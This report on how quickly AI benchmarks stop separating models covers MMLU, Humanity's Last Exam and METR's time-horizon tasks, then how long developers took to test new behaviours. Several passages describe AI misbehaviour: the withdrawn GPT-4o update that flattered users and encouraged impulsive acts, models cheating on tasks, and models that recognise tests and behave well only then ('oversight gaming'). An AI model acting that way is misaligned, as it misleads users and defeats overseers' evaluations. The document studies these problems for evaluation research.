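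About half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, too few to study a trend. For the rest, the team plotted the record scores over time and kept only curves with at least five records spread over at least a year. This left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks (some benchmarks have more than one kind of score). A clustering program then sorted the curves by shape.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
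|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then flat | 378 | 35% |
| Flat, then a late jump | 241 | 22% |

In the last group, which makes up over a fifth of the curves, scores stayed flat for a long time before rising sharply. Anyone who measured those benchmarks during the flat years would have found closely bunched scores and might have concluded that the tests were no longer useful, retiring them too early. The slides by Akhtar and colleagues give the first version of ARC-AGI as a recent example.

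Ott and colleagues checked 365 randomly chosen papers and estimated that the catalogue held only about a third of all record results. This estimate depends on the 14 papers in the sample that reported a new record, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 60%. Missing records make a curve look flatter than it was, which would inflate the "early rise, then flat" group. A curve also goes flat when researchers lose interest in a benchmark.

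Ott and colleagues concluded that many benchmarks quickly approached saturation or stagnation, especially in the years before their study, but they didn't give typical lifetimes in months or years. Their work appeared just before ChatGPT's release, so it offers little evidence about the benchmarks developers now use.

### MMLU, from 2020 to 2025

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces MMLU scores from the benchmark's publication in 2020, when GPT-3 had the best score at 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, about 30 months after publication. Two later OpenAI models reached 88.7% (GPT-4o, in 2024) and 90.2% (GPT-4.1, a year later).

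The best of these scores rose by 42.5 points in the first two and a half years and by less than 4 in the next two. Lee puts the practical ceiling near 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. GPT-4's score was already most of the way to that ceiling.

By mid-2024 there was direct evidence that MMLU scores understated differences between models. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were about 1 point apart on MMLU but 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options where MMLU has four. Changing the prompt can shift a model's MMLU score by well over 1 point. MMLU therefore stopped being much use for comparing the best models at some point between early 2023 and mid-2024, when it was two and a half to four years old.

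AI companies kept reporting MMLU scores for at least a year after the scores were no longer very informative. Lee wrote in April 2026 that the companies had stopped reporting them within the past year.

### Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025 to 2026

Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, also helped create its best-known successor, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It came out on 24 January 2025 and has questions in dozens of subjects. The name refers to the hope that it would be the last closed-ended academic test anyone needed to write.

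Stanford HAI puts the best initial accuracy on the exam at under 10%, while Lee gives 13.4%, for OpenAI's o3-mini. Both are probably right, because OpenAI released o3-mini about a week after the exam came out.

| Date | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At release, January 2025 | Under 10% | Stanford HAI |
| End of 2025 | 38.3% | Stanford HAI |
| April 2026 | 44.7% | Lee |
| October 2026 | 61.4% | Artificial Analysis |

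The latest figure, for Claude Opus 5.5, comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, which lists the company's own runs of the test. The table combines results from evaluators who may have used different settings, but the rise in scores is much too large for those differences to explain.

At 61.4%, the exam is not saturated in the sense of being nearly solved. It is unclear how much room for improvement remains, because FutureHouse found disputed answers in the chemistry and biology questions, and a model would have to match the answer key's mistakes to score 100%.

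The exam's ability to rank the very best models is already limited, however. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, ranks one model above another on its own leaderboard only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Claude Fable 5.1 was second in the October results with 59.1%. On 2,500 questions, each score has a margin of about 1.9 points either way, so the top model's interval runs from 59.5% to 63.3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 57.2% to 61.0%. Because these overlap, the two models would share first place under Scale AI's rule.

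Akhtar and colleagues found an 11.4-point gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on Humanity's Last Exam, which gave an index of 0.22. Top models were much easier to tell apart on this exam than on MMLU, and a buyer could still have used it to distinguish a leading model from a good one.

Still, the exam was only 21 months old, and its best score was 61.4%, when Artificial Analysis dropped it from its prominent index. By contrast, the exam's predecessor, MMLU, stayed in use for a year or more after it had stopped being useful.

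### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

In the highlights of one chapter, Stanford HAI states that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months", but a few pages later it says that harder tests often stay useful for "only a few years". The example next to the first claim is Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best score rose by 30 points in a year, to 38.3%. That is very fast progress, but the test was still far from saturated.

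MMLU-Pro, released in June 2024, fits the claim better. By early 2026, less than two years later, the top 15 models on its leaderboard scored between 87.0% and 91.2%, and the first and fifth were 2.6 points apart. Those scores give a saturation index of about 0.67, just short of "high".

A rapid rise in scores is poor evidence on its own that a benchmark has stopped telling models apart. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025, and by February 2026 the best system had already reached 84.6%. Yet the 15 leading entries, some of them the same model at different settings, ranged from 38.5% to 84.6%, so the benchmark still separated models very well.

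The best evidence that benchmark lifetimes are getting shorter comes from comparing how quickly scores rose on MMLU and GPQA. On MMLU, the best score took about 30 months to rise from 43.9% to 86.4%. On GPQA, it took just over a year to rise from 38.8%, at the test's release in November 2023, to 87.7%, when OpenAI announced o3 in late 2024. The gain on GPQA was slightly larger, even though its questions were supposed to be harder. This comparison covers only two benchmarks, but the difference in speed is large.

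Some benchmarks were already short-lived before GPT-3, though. Language researchers released GLUE, a major test, in 2018 and replaced it with SuperGLUE about a year later, in 2019. MATH lasted longer than GLUE despite being newer. The best score in its March 2021 paper was 6.9%, and models took about four years to reach 99% on the 500-problem version. A test's difficulty at release seems to affect its lifetime at least as much as its release year.

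Comparing old benchmarks with new ones can also make lifetimes appear to shrink when they haven't. Suppose benchmarks from the start of 2020 and the start of 2025 have the same lifetimes, spread evenly between one and six years. By the end of 2026, all the 2020 benchmarks have worn out, after an average of three and a half years. The only 2025 benchmarks that have worn out are those that lasted under two years, and they lasted a year and a half on average. Someone who looks only at worn-out benchmarks will wrongly conclude that lifetimes have more than halved. Many claims that benchmarks are wearing out faster have this weakness, because the more durable recent benchmarks are still in use.

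Models' scores climbed much faster on GPQA than on MMLU, so the lifetimes of exam-style tests have probably shortened since 2020. It is much less certain that they have shrunk from years to months. To find out, someone would have to record when each benchmark's leading scores became too close to separate, and include the benchmarks where this hasn't happened yet. Akhtar and colleagues have suggested a live index that could supply those dates, but it would depend on public leaderboards, many of which are out of date.

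## How long does it take to extend a test that models have outgrown?

In February 2026, a model nearly reached the limit of the best-known test from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR took nine months to release longer tasks. At the pace of improvement reported with the new results, the length of tasks that leading models could handle grew more than fivefold over those nine months.

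The test measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs to do the task. METR has dated its revisions to the test, so they provide an unusually clear record of how long an extension takes and what slows it down.

### From human hours to a time horizon

METR first gives its tasks to people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If three people take one, two and four hours, the ordinary average is 2.3 hours and the geometric mean is 2.

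The model then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, some tasks need repairs, and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated.

METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is:

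P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a β of 1, the curve predicts success on 80% of attempts at a half-hour task, 50% at a two-hour task and 20% at an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

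In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR explained that it chose task length as its measure because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out single steps. Unlike a percentage score, length also has no obvious maximum, so METR can in principle always add a longer task.

### March 2025 to November 2026

| Date | What METR did | A leading model's 50% horizon, with 95% interval |
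|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2025 | Published the first version, with 170 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 56 minutes (28–94 minutes) |
| 29 January 2026 | Released version 1.1, with 228 tasks | Claude Opus 4.5: 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2 hours) |
| 20 February 2026 | Added Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3–66 hours), as given in March |
| 8 May 2026 | Warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable | No reliable figure above 16 hours |
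| 20 November 2026 | Published results from longer tasks | GPT-6 Astra: about a human work week |

The first version showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019. Most of its tasks took people eight hours or less, and by late 2025 leading models could complete many of them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR was already building longer tasks.

Version 1.1 came ten months after the first. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat. The new tasks all came from HCAST, a collection METR already had, and had passed its quality checks after the first version came out. The update took this long even though much of the work was checking and repairing existing tasks.

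The update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which reduced the uncertainty. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Extending the test also changed the scale. The horizon of one GPT-4 version fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 older models, partly because some were no longer available. Extending a test always makes new results somewhat less comparable with old ones, and waiting makes this worse because developers withdraw more old models.

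The improvement lasted 22 days, until METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February. The upper end of the model's interval was more than 12 times the lower end. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test was nearly saturated, and reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks at least some of the time, all of which METR expected to take people more than eight hours. To put an upper limit on a horizon, an evaluator needs tasks that the model fails, and few were left, so the results would have looked much the same whether the true horizon was 15 hours or 50.

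With so few failures, the choice of curve also began to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though this was a strictly better performance. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

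METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, said that even the expanded suite was nearly saturated and that METR would have to design longer tasks. On 8 May, 99 days after version 1.1 came out, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and issued the warning about results above 16 hours.

The chart then gained no new results for more than six months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the Mythos result as the chart's last point. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a published horizon, and gave limited staff capacity as one reason for gaps in coverage.

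#### The longer tasks

METR published its new results on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on tasks relevant to how much AI could speed up AI research. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The new suite has more open-ended work and tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review. On the long tasks, models such as GPT-6 Astra could handle about a week of human work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

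Models did worse where the work called for judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed tests useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by these results. Developers train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but a choice of research direction is harder to check this way.

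Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. A work week is roughly 40 hours, so models reached the top of that range a month early.

### The price of a human baseline

Task length may have no maximum, but METR has to pay people by the hour to attempt the tasks in order to measure it. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work. At $320 an hour, that would cost just over $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks and running a model.

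These hours are also enough only if both people succeed, because METR's average leaves out failures. If half the attempts fail after a full 32 hours, two successes per task require about 6,400 hours. Twenty people working full time could do that in eight weeks, which is manageable. It is harder to find 20 suitable specialists who will each spend two months on work that no employer needs.

METR has therefore estimated the human times for most of the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all 228 tasks lacked a valid human time, but among tasks of eight hours or more, 26 of 31 (84%) lacked one. Version 1.1 more than doubled the number of long tasks, yet the number with a measured time fell from six to five.

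Estimating a task's length is only somewhat less accurate than timing one person doing it. In METR's modelling note, 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's "true" length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Under the note's model of the errors, two successful attempts would narrow this to a factor of about two. The 3,200 hours would therefore reduce the error from a factor of four to about two, which is useful but takes a lot of work.

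Errors of this size do more harm among the longest tasks, because some tasks will be listed there only because somebody overestimated their length. A model that solves them appears stronger than it is. The modelling note's rough correction lowers leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but its author could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Working conditions also affect the times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes people working in the same restricted computer environment as the model, with web access but normally without AI assistance. For the few tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, METR allowed AI tools and set an eight-hour limit. As more professionals do all their work with AI, times measured without it will reflect the working conditions of fewer of them.

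Newer tests of research skill need even more preparation. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares models' judgement in planning experiments with that of experts, recruited 24 people with recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. It paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting the tasks, a total of between 96 and 384 hours of study.

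### How long will a longer suite last?

Suppose the best model has a horizon of *h* hours, which doubles every *d* months. After *m* months the horizon is h × 2^(m/d). If a suite's longest tasks take *T* hours, the model reaches them after:

useful life in months = d × log₂(T/h)

If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, and models can now complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, they will outgrow a suite of tasks up to 32 hours long in 3.6 months. Extending the longest tasks to 64 hours adds only another 3.6 months, but doubles the time a person needs to attempt them.

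The building time comes out of this useful life. If the team needs *b* months to build the suite and wants it to last *u* months after publication, the longest tasks must take:

T = h × 2^((b + u)/d)

A nine-month build, like the interval between Opus 4.6 and the new results, spans two and a half doublings. The longest tasks must then take about 90 hours for the test to be useful even on the day it is published. The table gives other cases, starting from 16 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

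| Time to build | Longest task needed to be useful on publication | To last 6 more months | To last 12 more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 29 hours | 91 hours | 287 hours |
| 6 months | 51 hours | 161 hours | 512 hours |
| 9 months | 91 hours | 287 hours | 912 hours |

Building the test six months faster either gives it six more months of use or reduces the required task length by a factor of about three. If the test takes nine months to build and must last a year, its tasks need to be 912 hours long. Two attempts at each of fifty such tasks would take 91,200 hours, or about 45 years of full-time work for one person. METR would need shortcuts well before tasks reached that length.

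The formula assumes a constant doubling time, and the answer depends heavily on its length. A test that takes nine months to build needs tasks of about 68 hours if the doubling time is 131 days, as METR estimated in January, but only 39 hours if it is the original seven months. A team has to choose task lengths at the start of the build, when it doesn't know which rate will apply.

It is also generous to assume that a suite stays useful until the horizon reaches the length of its longest task. None of METR's old tasks took more than 30 hours, yet METR stopped trusting results at a horizon of 16 hours. By that ratio, the 90-hour minimum becomes about 170 hours, or more than four working weeks.

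Models outgrew version 1.1 sooner than the formula predicts. The best published horizon at its release was 5.3 hours, so at 3.6 months per doubling, models should have taken 5.7 months to reach 16 hours. METR issued its warning after 3.3 months. The formula's forecast for November is too high. At the same rate, 12 hours in February would have become 68, but the reported horizon was a work week. Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the suite was different in November, so neither error is strong evidence that progress sped up or slowed down. The formula is good enough to show that a suite that takes nine months to build needs much longer tasks, but it isn't precise enough to set a publication date.

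### Do the hours measure difficulty?

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested an assumption behind METR's curve, that a task becomes harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time it takes a human. They estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found it close to METR's assumption except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

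When Nguyen and Fithian held back groups of tasks and predicted the results, their curves did better than the baseline, a version of METR's method, on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest models, the two methods' curves were nearly the same. They do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons.

Their finding matters more for tasks that don't exist yet. They see no reason in advance to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours. If 300-hour tasks are barely harder for a model than 30-hour ones, models will almost immediately outgrow a suite that contains both. If difficulty rises more steeply than before, the suite will last longer than the formula predicts. A team can only find out by building the tasks and testing models on them.

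Lewis (2026) goes further and argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. If so, a doubled horizon need not mean doubled ability, or the same improvement as the previous doubling. This objection doesn't affect the useful-life formula, which compares hours with hours, but it makes the claim that AI is "improving exponentially" harder to defend.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post of 29 November, reran the analysis to account for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

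METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts. The people who give up might well have needed longest, so the published times may be too short. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The modelling note's correction for noise lowers them, so it is hard to say whether current horizons are too high or too low overall.

If all human times are overstated by the same factor, a suite's useful life doesn't change, because *T* and *h* are both multiplied by that factor. If only the longest times are overstated, the useful life is shorter. For example, if the tasks listed at 90 hours really take 45, the suite loses one doubling, or 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler also points out that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, though checking for this bias requires more data.

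#### Few tasks and a 50% pass mark

Even a perfect curve would rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that only 14 tasks covered the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 scored. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

METR's modelling note provides a partial check by leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. This hardly changes the 50% horizon for most models, but Opus 4.6's falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, whose problems reward the kind of optimisation that Opus 4.6 is generally good at, so it could have occurred without cheating. But just five of the 228 tasks accounted for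 most of the drop.

Critics also object to the 50% horizon, saying that nobody would employ a person who failed half the time. METR reports an 80% horizon too, which for Opus 4.6 was only a little over an hour. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

The 80% figure is shaky. METR (2026) admits that it was "kind of an afterthought" in a note on the method's limitations. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks.

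In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) argues that 80% horizons are roughly ten times too high because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on the easier half of one-hour tasks and 45% of the time on the harder half. It would succeed about 80% of the time on a one-hour task of middling difficulty, but only 70% of the time on a one-hour task picked at random.

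However, METR fits its curve to actual passes and failures, so the hard tasks already lower it. The alternative curves in its modelling note often raised the 80% horizon and sometimes doubled it. Moss's factor of ten therefore looks doubtful, but because some corrections raise the 80% horizon and others lower it, it is a weak basis for any precise claim. Moss also found that the error would shift forecasts of future capability by no more than about a year.

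### Benchmark hours and real work

The day after METR published its new results, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons of this kind greatly exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

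In a second comparison, the best models available on 1 September had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Naam's benchmark figures are METR-style hours converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than METR's own measurements. An error in the conversion would therefore affect the ratios. Naam answers this objection in an addendum, as well as the objections that Anthropic's models may be far ahead and that some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. METR normally knows that a person has finished a task or has an expert's estimate of how long it would take, whereas a researcher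 may give an agent an idea that could never have worked.

The two scales also measure human time differently. METR's contractors start a task without knowing its context, as a new hire would, and METR says its times are probably longer than experts need in their own jobs. A repair that takes an OpenAI engineer 20 minutes might take a contractor two hours, because the engineer already knows the code. A model that completes it half the time would have a 20-minute horizon measured by the engineer's time and a two-hour horizon measured by the contractor's. Some of the gap therefore comes from whose time is measured, though probably not a factor of 33.

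Much of the rest is likely to be real. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking, and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of a professional's job. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people, rather than automatic tests, judge the whole result. OpenAI's researchers presumably give models plenty of work that depends on earlier conversations and has no answer key.

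If Naam is roughly right, a test can overstate models' ability and lag behind it at the same time. By May, the tasks in METR's suite were too short to establish an upper limit on the best models' performance on tidy tasks. Yet a manager who read "16 hours" as two days of an employee's work would still have expected far too much of the models. Adding longer tasks of the same tidy kind would establish the upper limit but wouldn't correct the manager's expectations.

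Researchers could measure how much of the gap comes from the units by timing outside contractors on a sample of OpenAI's or Google's internal tasks. They would need the company's permission to show the contractors its code, and the same expensive human hours that METR has struggled to collect for its own tests.

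## How long did it take to measure behaviours that no one was testing for?

METR knew what its longer tasks had to measure, but nobody had a similar plan when users found that GPT-3 could do sums it normally got wrong, or when ChatGPT began to flatter people who asked it for advice. In three of the five well-known cases below, routine testing began one to three years after the first public report. Routine testing of agents working in groups had barely begun by August 2026.

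"By" in the table marks an event that may have happened earlier than the date given.

| Capability or behaviour | First report | First usable test | First routine use by a developer | First use in a decision or rule | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | July 2020 | Questions by 2016; prompting method late 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | Noticing |
| Sycophancy | By 2022 | 2022 | OpenAI: after April 2025 | Unknown | Adopting |
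| Emotional reliance on chatbots | By October 2024 | Research studies by April 2025; OpenAI's release test October 2025 | OpenAI: October 2025 | Unknown | Building |
| Recognising a test | March 2024 | May 2025 | By September 2025 | Unknown | Building |
| Agents behaving worse in groups | By April 2026 | By April 2026 | Not yet routine in August 2026 | Unknown | Adopting |

The decision column is blank partly because developers rarely announce that a test result stopped a release. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to let bad behaviour block a launch, but the column is for dates when a test result was actually used in a decision.

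### Sums that GPT-3 could do when asked differently

OpenAI reported in its GPT-3 paper that the model was poor at simple multiplication. In July 2020 early users got around this by setting up a dialogue in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time, according to *NN Inner Monologue*, a reference page kept by the essayist Gwern Branwen. Some of them were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3.

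Small improvements on each step make a large difference over several steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve a five-step problem 59% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve it 95% of the time. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) explains that writing the steps down also lets the model spend more computation on a hard problem and refer back to earlier results. In the paper's tests, a large Google model evaluated polynomials correctly 8.8% of the time when it answered directly and 20.1% when it wrote out the steps.

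In another of their experiments, the team nearly missed the gain because of the scoring rule. The model had to work out what short computer programs would produce, and the rule required the result to be labelled "output". The model kept using the program's own name, "v0", so it scored roughly zero. Once the team accepted "v0", the score was 26.5%, compared with 11% for direct answers.

Wei, Wang and colleagues published the best-known paper on the method, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in January 2022. They put eight worked examples into the prompt and left the models unchanged. In the current version of the paper, scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, more than doubled for the largest versions of GPT and Google's PaLM. In two control experiments, the model wrote either a row of dots before answering or its reasoning after the answer, and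 it scored about the same as with the ordinary prompt. This suggests that the reasoning itself produced the gain, and that the model had to write it before the answer.

That was 18 months after the users' discovery. A shortage of tests explains little of the delay, since one of the five problem sets that Wei and colleagues used dates from 2016. But the users' evidence was hard to judge. In the LessWrong post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early user gets GPT-3 to add up a list by splitting the job between separate conversations, but admits to almost quitting several times. One reader tried the same opening question and got much worse answers. Another worried that people would do a lot of the work themselves while writing the prompt.

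That was a fair worry in 2020. Wei and colleagues largely removed it by writing eight examples once and using them on four of the five problem sets. They also found that the method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones did worse than with an ordinary prompt. Anyone who had tried the users' trick on a small model would reasonably have concluded that it didn't work.

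Hobbyists had seen the capability, but measurement was delayed because the people who ran benchmarks had either not heard of it or not believed it. How much they underestimated GPT-3 in 2020 is uncertain, because the GPT-3 models in the 2022 paper were probably later versions that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and researchers have measured it in language models since 2022. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

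OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday it had noticed that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published that week, gives an unusually frank account of how the update passed review.

The automated tests had looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it.

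The user trial was misleading because people often enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model can score well. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and thought this had probably made the sycophancy worse. A model that learned to please people in training would therefore look better in the trial.

At least 28 months passed between the 2022 research and the update, and most of that delay was in adoption. Much as with datasets in the REF, the option was available for years before those in charge relied on it. A 2022 test might still have missed the problem with the update, because testing whether a model drops a correct answer when the user disagrees might not detect one that encourages a user's anger. But it would have given OpenAI a score to compare with the previous version's, which the testers' unease did not.

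OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behaviour based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if user trials looked good. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described GPT-5, released that August, as a meaningful improvement on sycophancy. OpenAI must have had some way of comparing the models by then, although the statement gives no sycophancy score.

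### Emotional reliance on chatbots

People were forming attachments to chatbots well before ChatGPT existed. Replika, an app that offers a simulated companion, opened to the public in 2017. Emotional reliance was a public issue by October 2024 at the latest, when a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, another companion service, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's death.

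Researchers had begun to study emotional reliance on ChatGPT by about the end of April 2025. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to an OpenAI study of emotional use and to a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab. Yet OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o withdrawal that its research on emotional reliance had not become part of the release process. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

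Part of the difficulty was that the available research methods were too slow for a release schedule. To find out whether people come to depend on a chatbot, researchers have to follow them for some time, and a developer that updates its model every few weeks can't wait for the results. The developer needs a quicker substitute, such as a set of difficult conversations and a rule for scoring the model's replies.

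OpenAI published the first scores from such a substitute in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* on 27 October 2025. Another language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The August version of the default GPT-5 model passed 50.7% of the time, and the version released on 3 October passed 97.6%. On a new test of replies about mental health, the pass rate rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. OpenAI then added emotional reliance to its standard safety testing for future models, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

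In August, OpenAI stated that GPT-5 had improved meaningfully at avoiding emotional reliance, but the model then failed half of a test on the subject. The statement and the score can both be true, since GPT-4o may have been worse still, and OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use. But a reader reassured by the August statement would hardly have expected that score.

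The October score may also overstate how well the model does in real conversations, because OpenAI created the test with the same release that raised the score. The test also covers only what the model writes. Even if every reply complies with the policy, users could grow dependent on a chatbot because it is pleasant and always available.

Routine testing began six months after the research studies and a year after the Florida lawsuit. It began eight years after Replika was released, but the release of a companion app is not a report of harm. Most of the delay after harm was reported went into building a test that a developer could run between releases, and OpenAI adopted its own test as soon as it had one. Lawmakers acted at about the same time, without waiting for test results. California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users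 who express suicidal thoughts, but it sets no limit on measured reliance.

### Models that recognise a test

In March 2024 an Anthropic employee described an odd result from a routine test of Claude 3 Opus. The model had to find one sentence about pizza toppings in a long collection of unrelated documents. It found the sentence, then added that somebody might have put it there as a joke or to see whether the model was paying attention.

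The story spread widely, but one remark couldn't show how often models recognise tests or whether they behave differently when they do. The sentence was so out of place that a model could have commented on it without any general ability to spot evaluations. Measuring that ability meant collecting examples of both tests and real use, then checking whether models could tell them apart better than chance. A group led by Joe Needham published such a collection in May 2025, with 1,000 items from 61 datasets. The best model did much better than chance but not as well as people. That September, Anthropic included its own measurements in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

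Fourteen months passed between the anecdote and the published test, and most of the difficulty was deciding what to count. OpenAI's 2026 system card covering GPT-6 Astra uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader or monitor will treat the model's work, and "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the result. A model that considers whether a grader will accept a rounded number is metagaming, probably harmlessly. If it behaves well only because it has concluded that the conversation is a test, that is oversight gaming.

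OpenAI later revised this part of the card to stress that it counts only metagaming that appears in the model's written reasoning. It also removed a chart comparing measurements because the chart had caused confusion. The count misses cases where a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its reasoning, so a falling rate could mean that models recognise fewer tests or that they mention them less often.

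This delay has wider effects than the others because it makes other behavioural tests less useful. A developer that adopts a sycophancy test promptly will still underestimate how much its model flatters people if the model flatters them less when it recognises the test.

### Agents acting in groups

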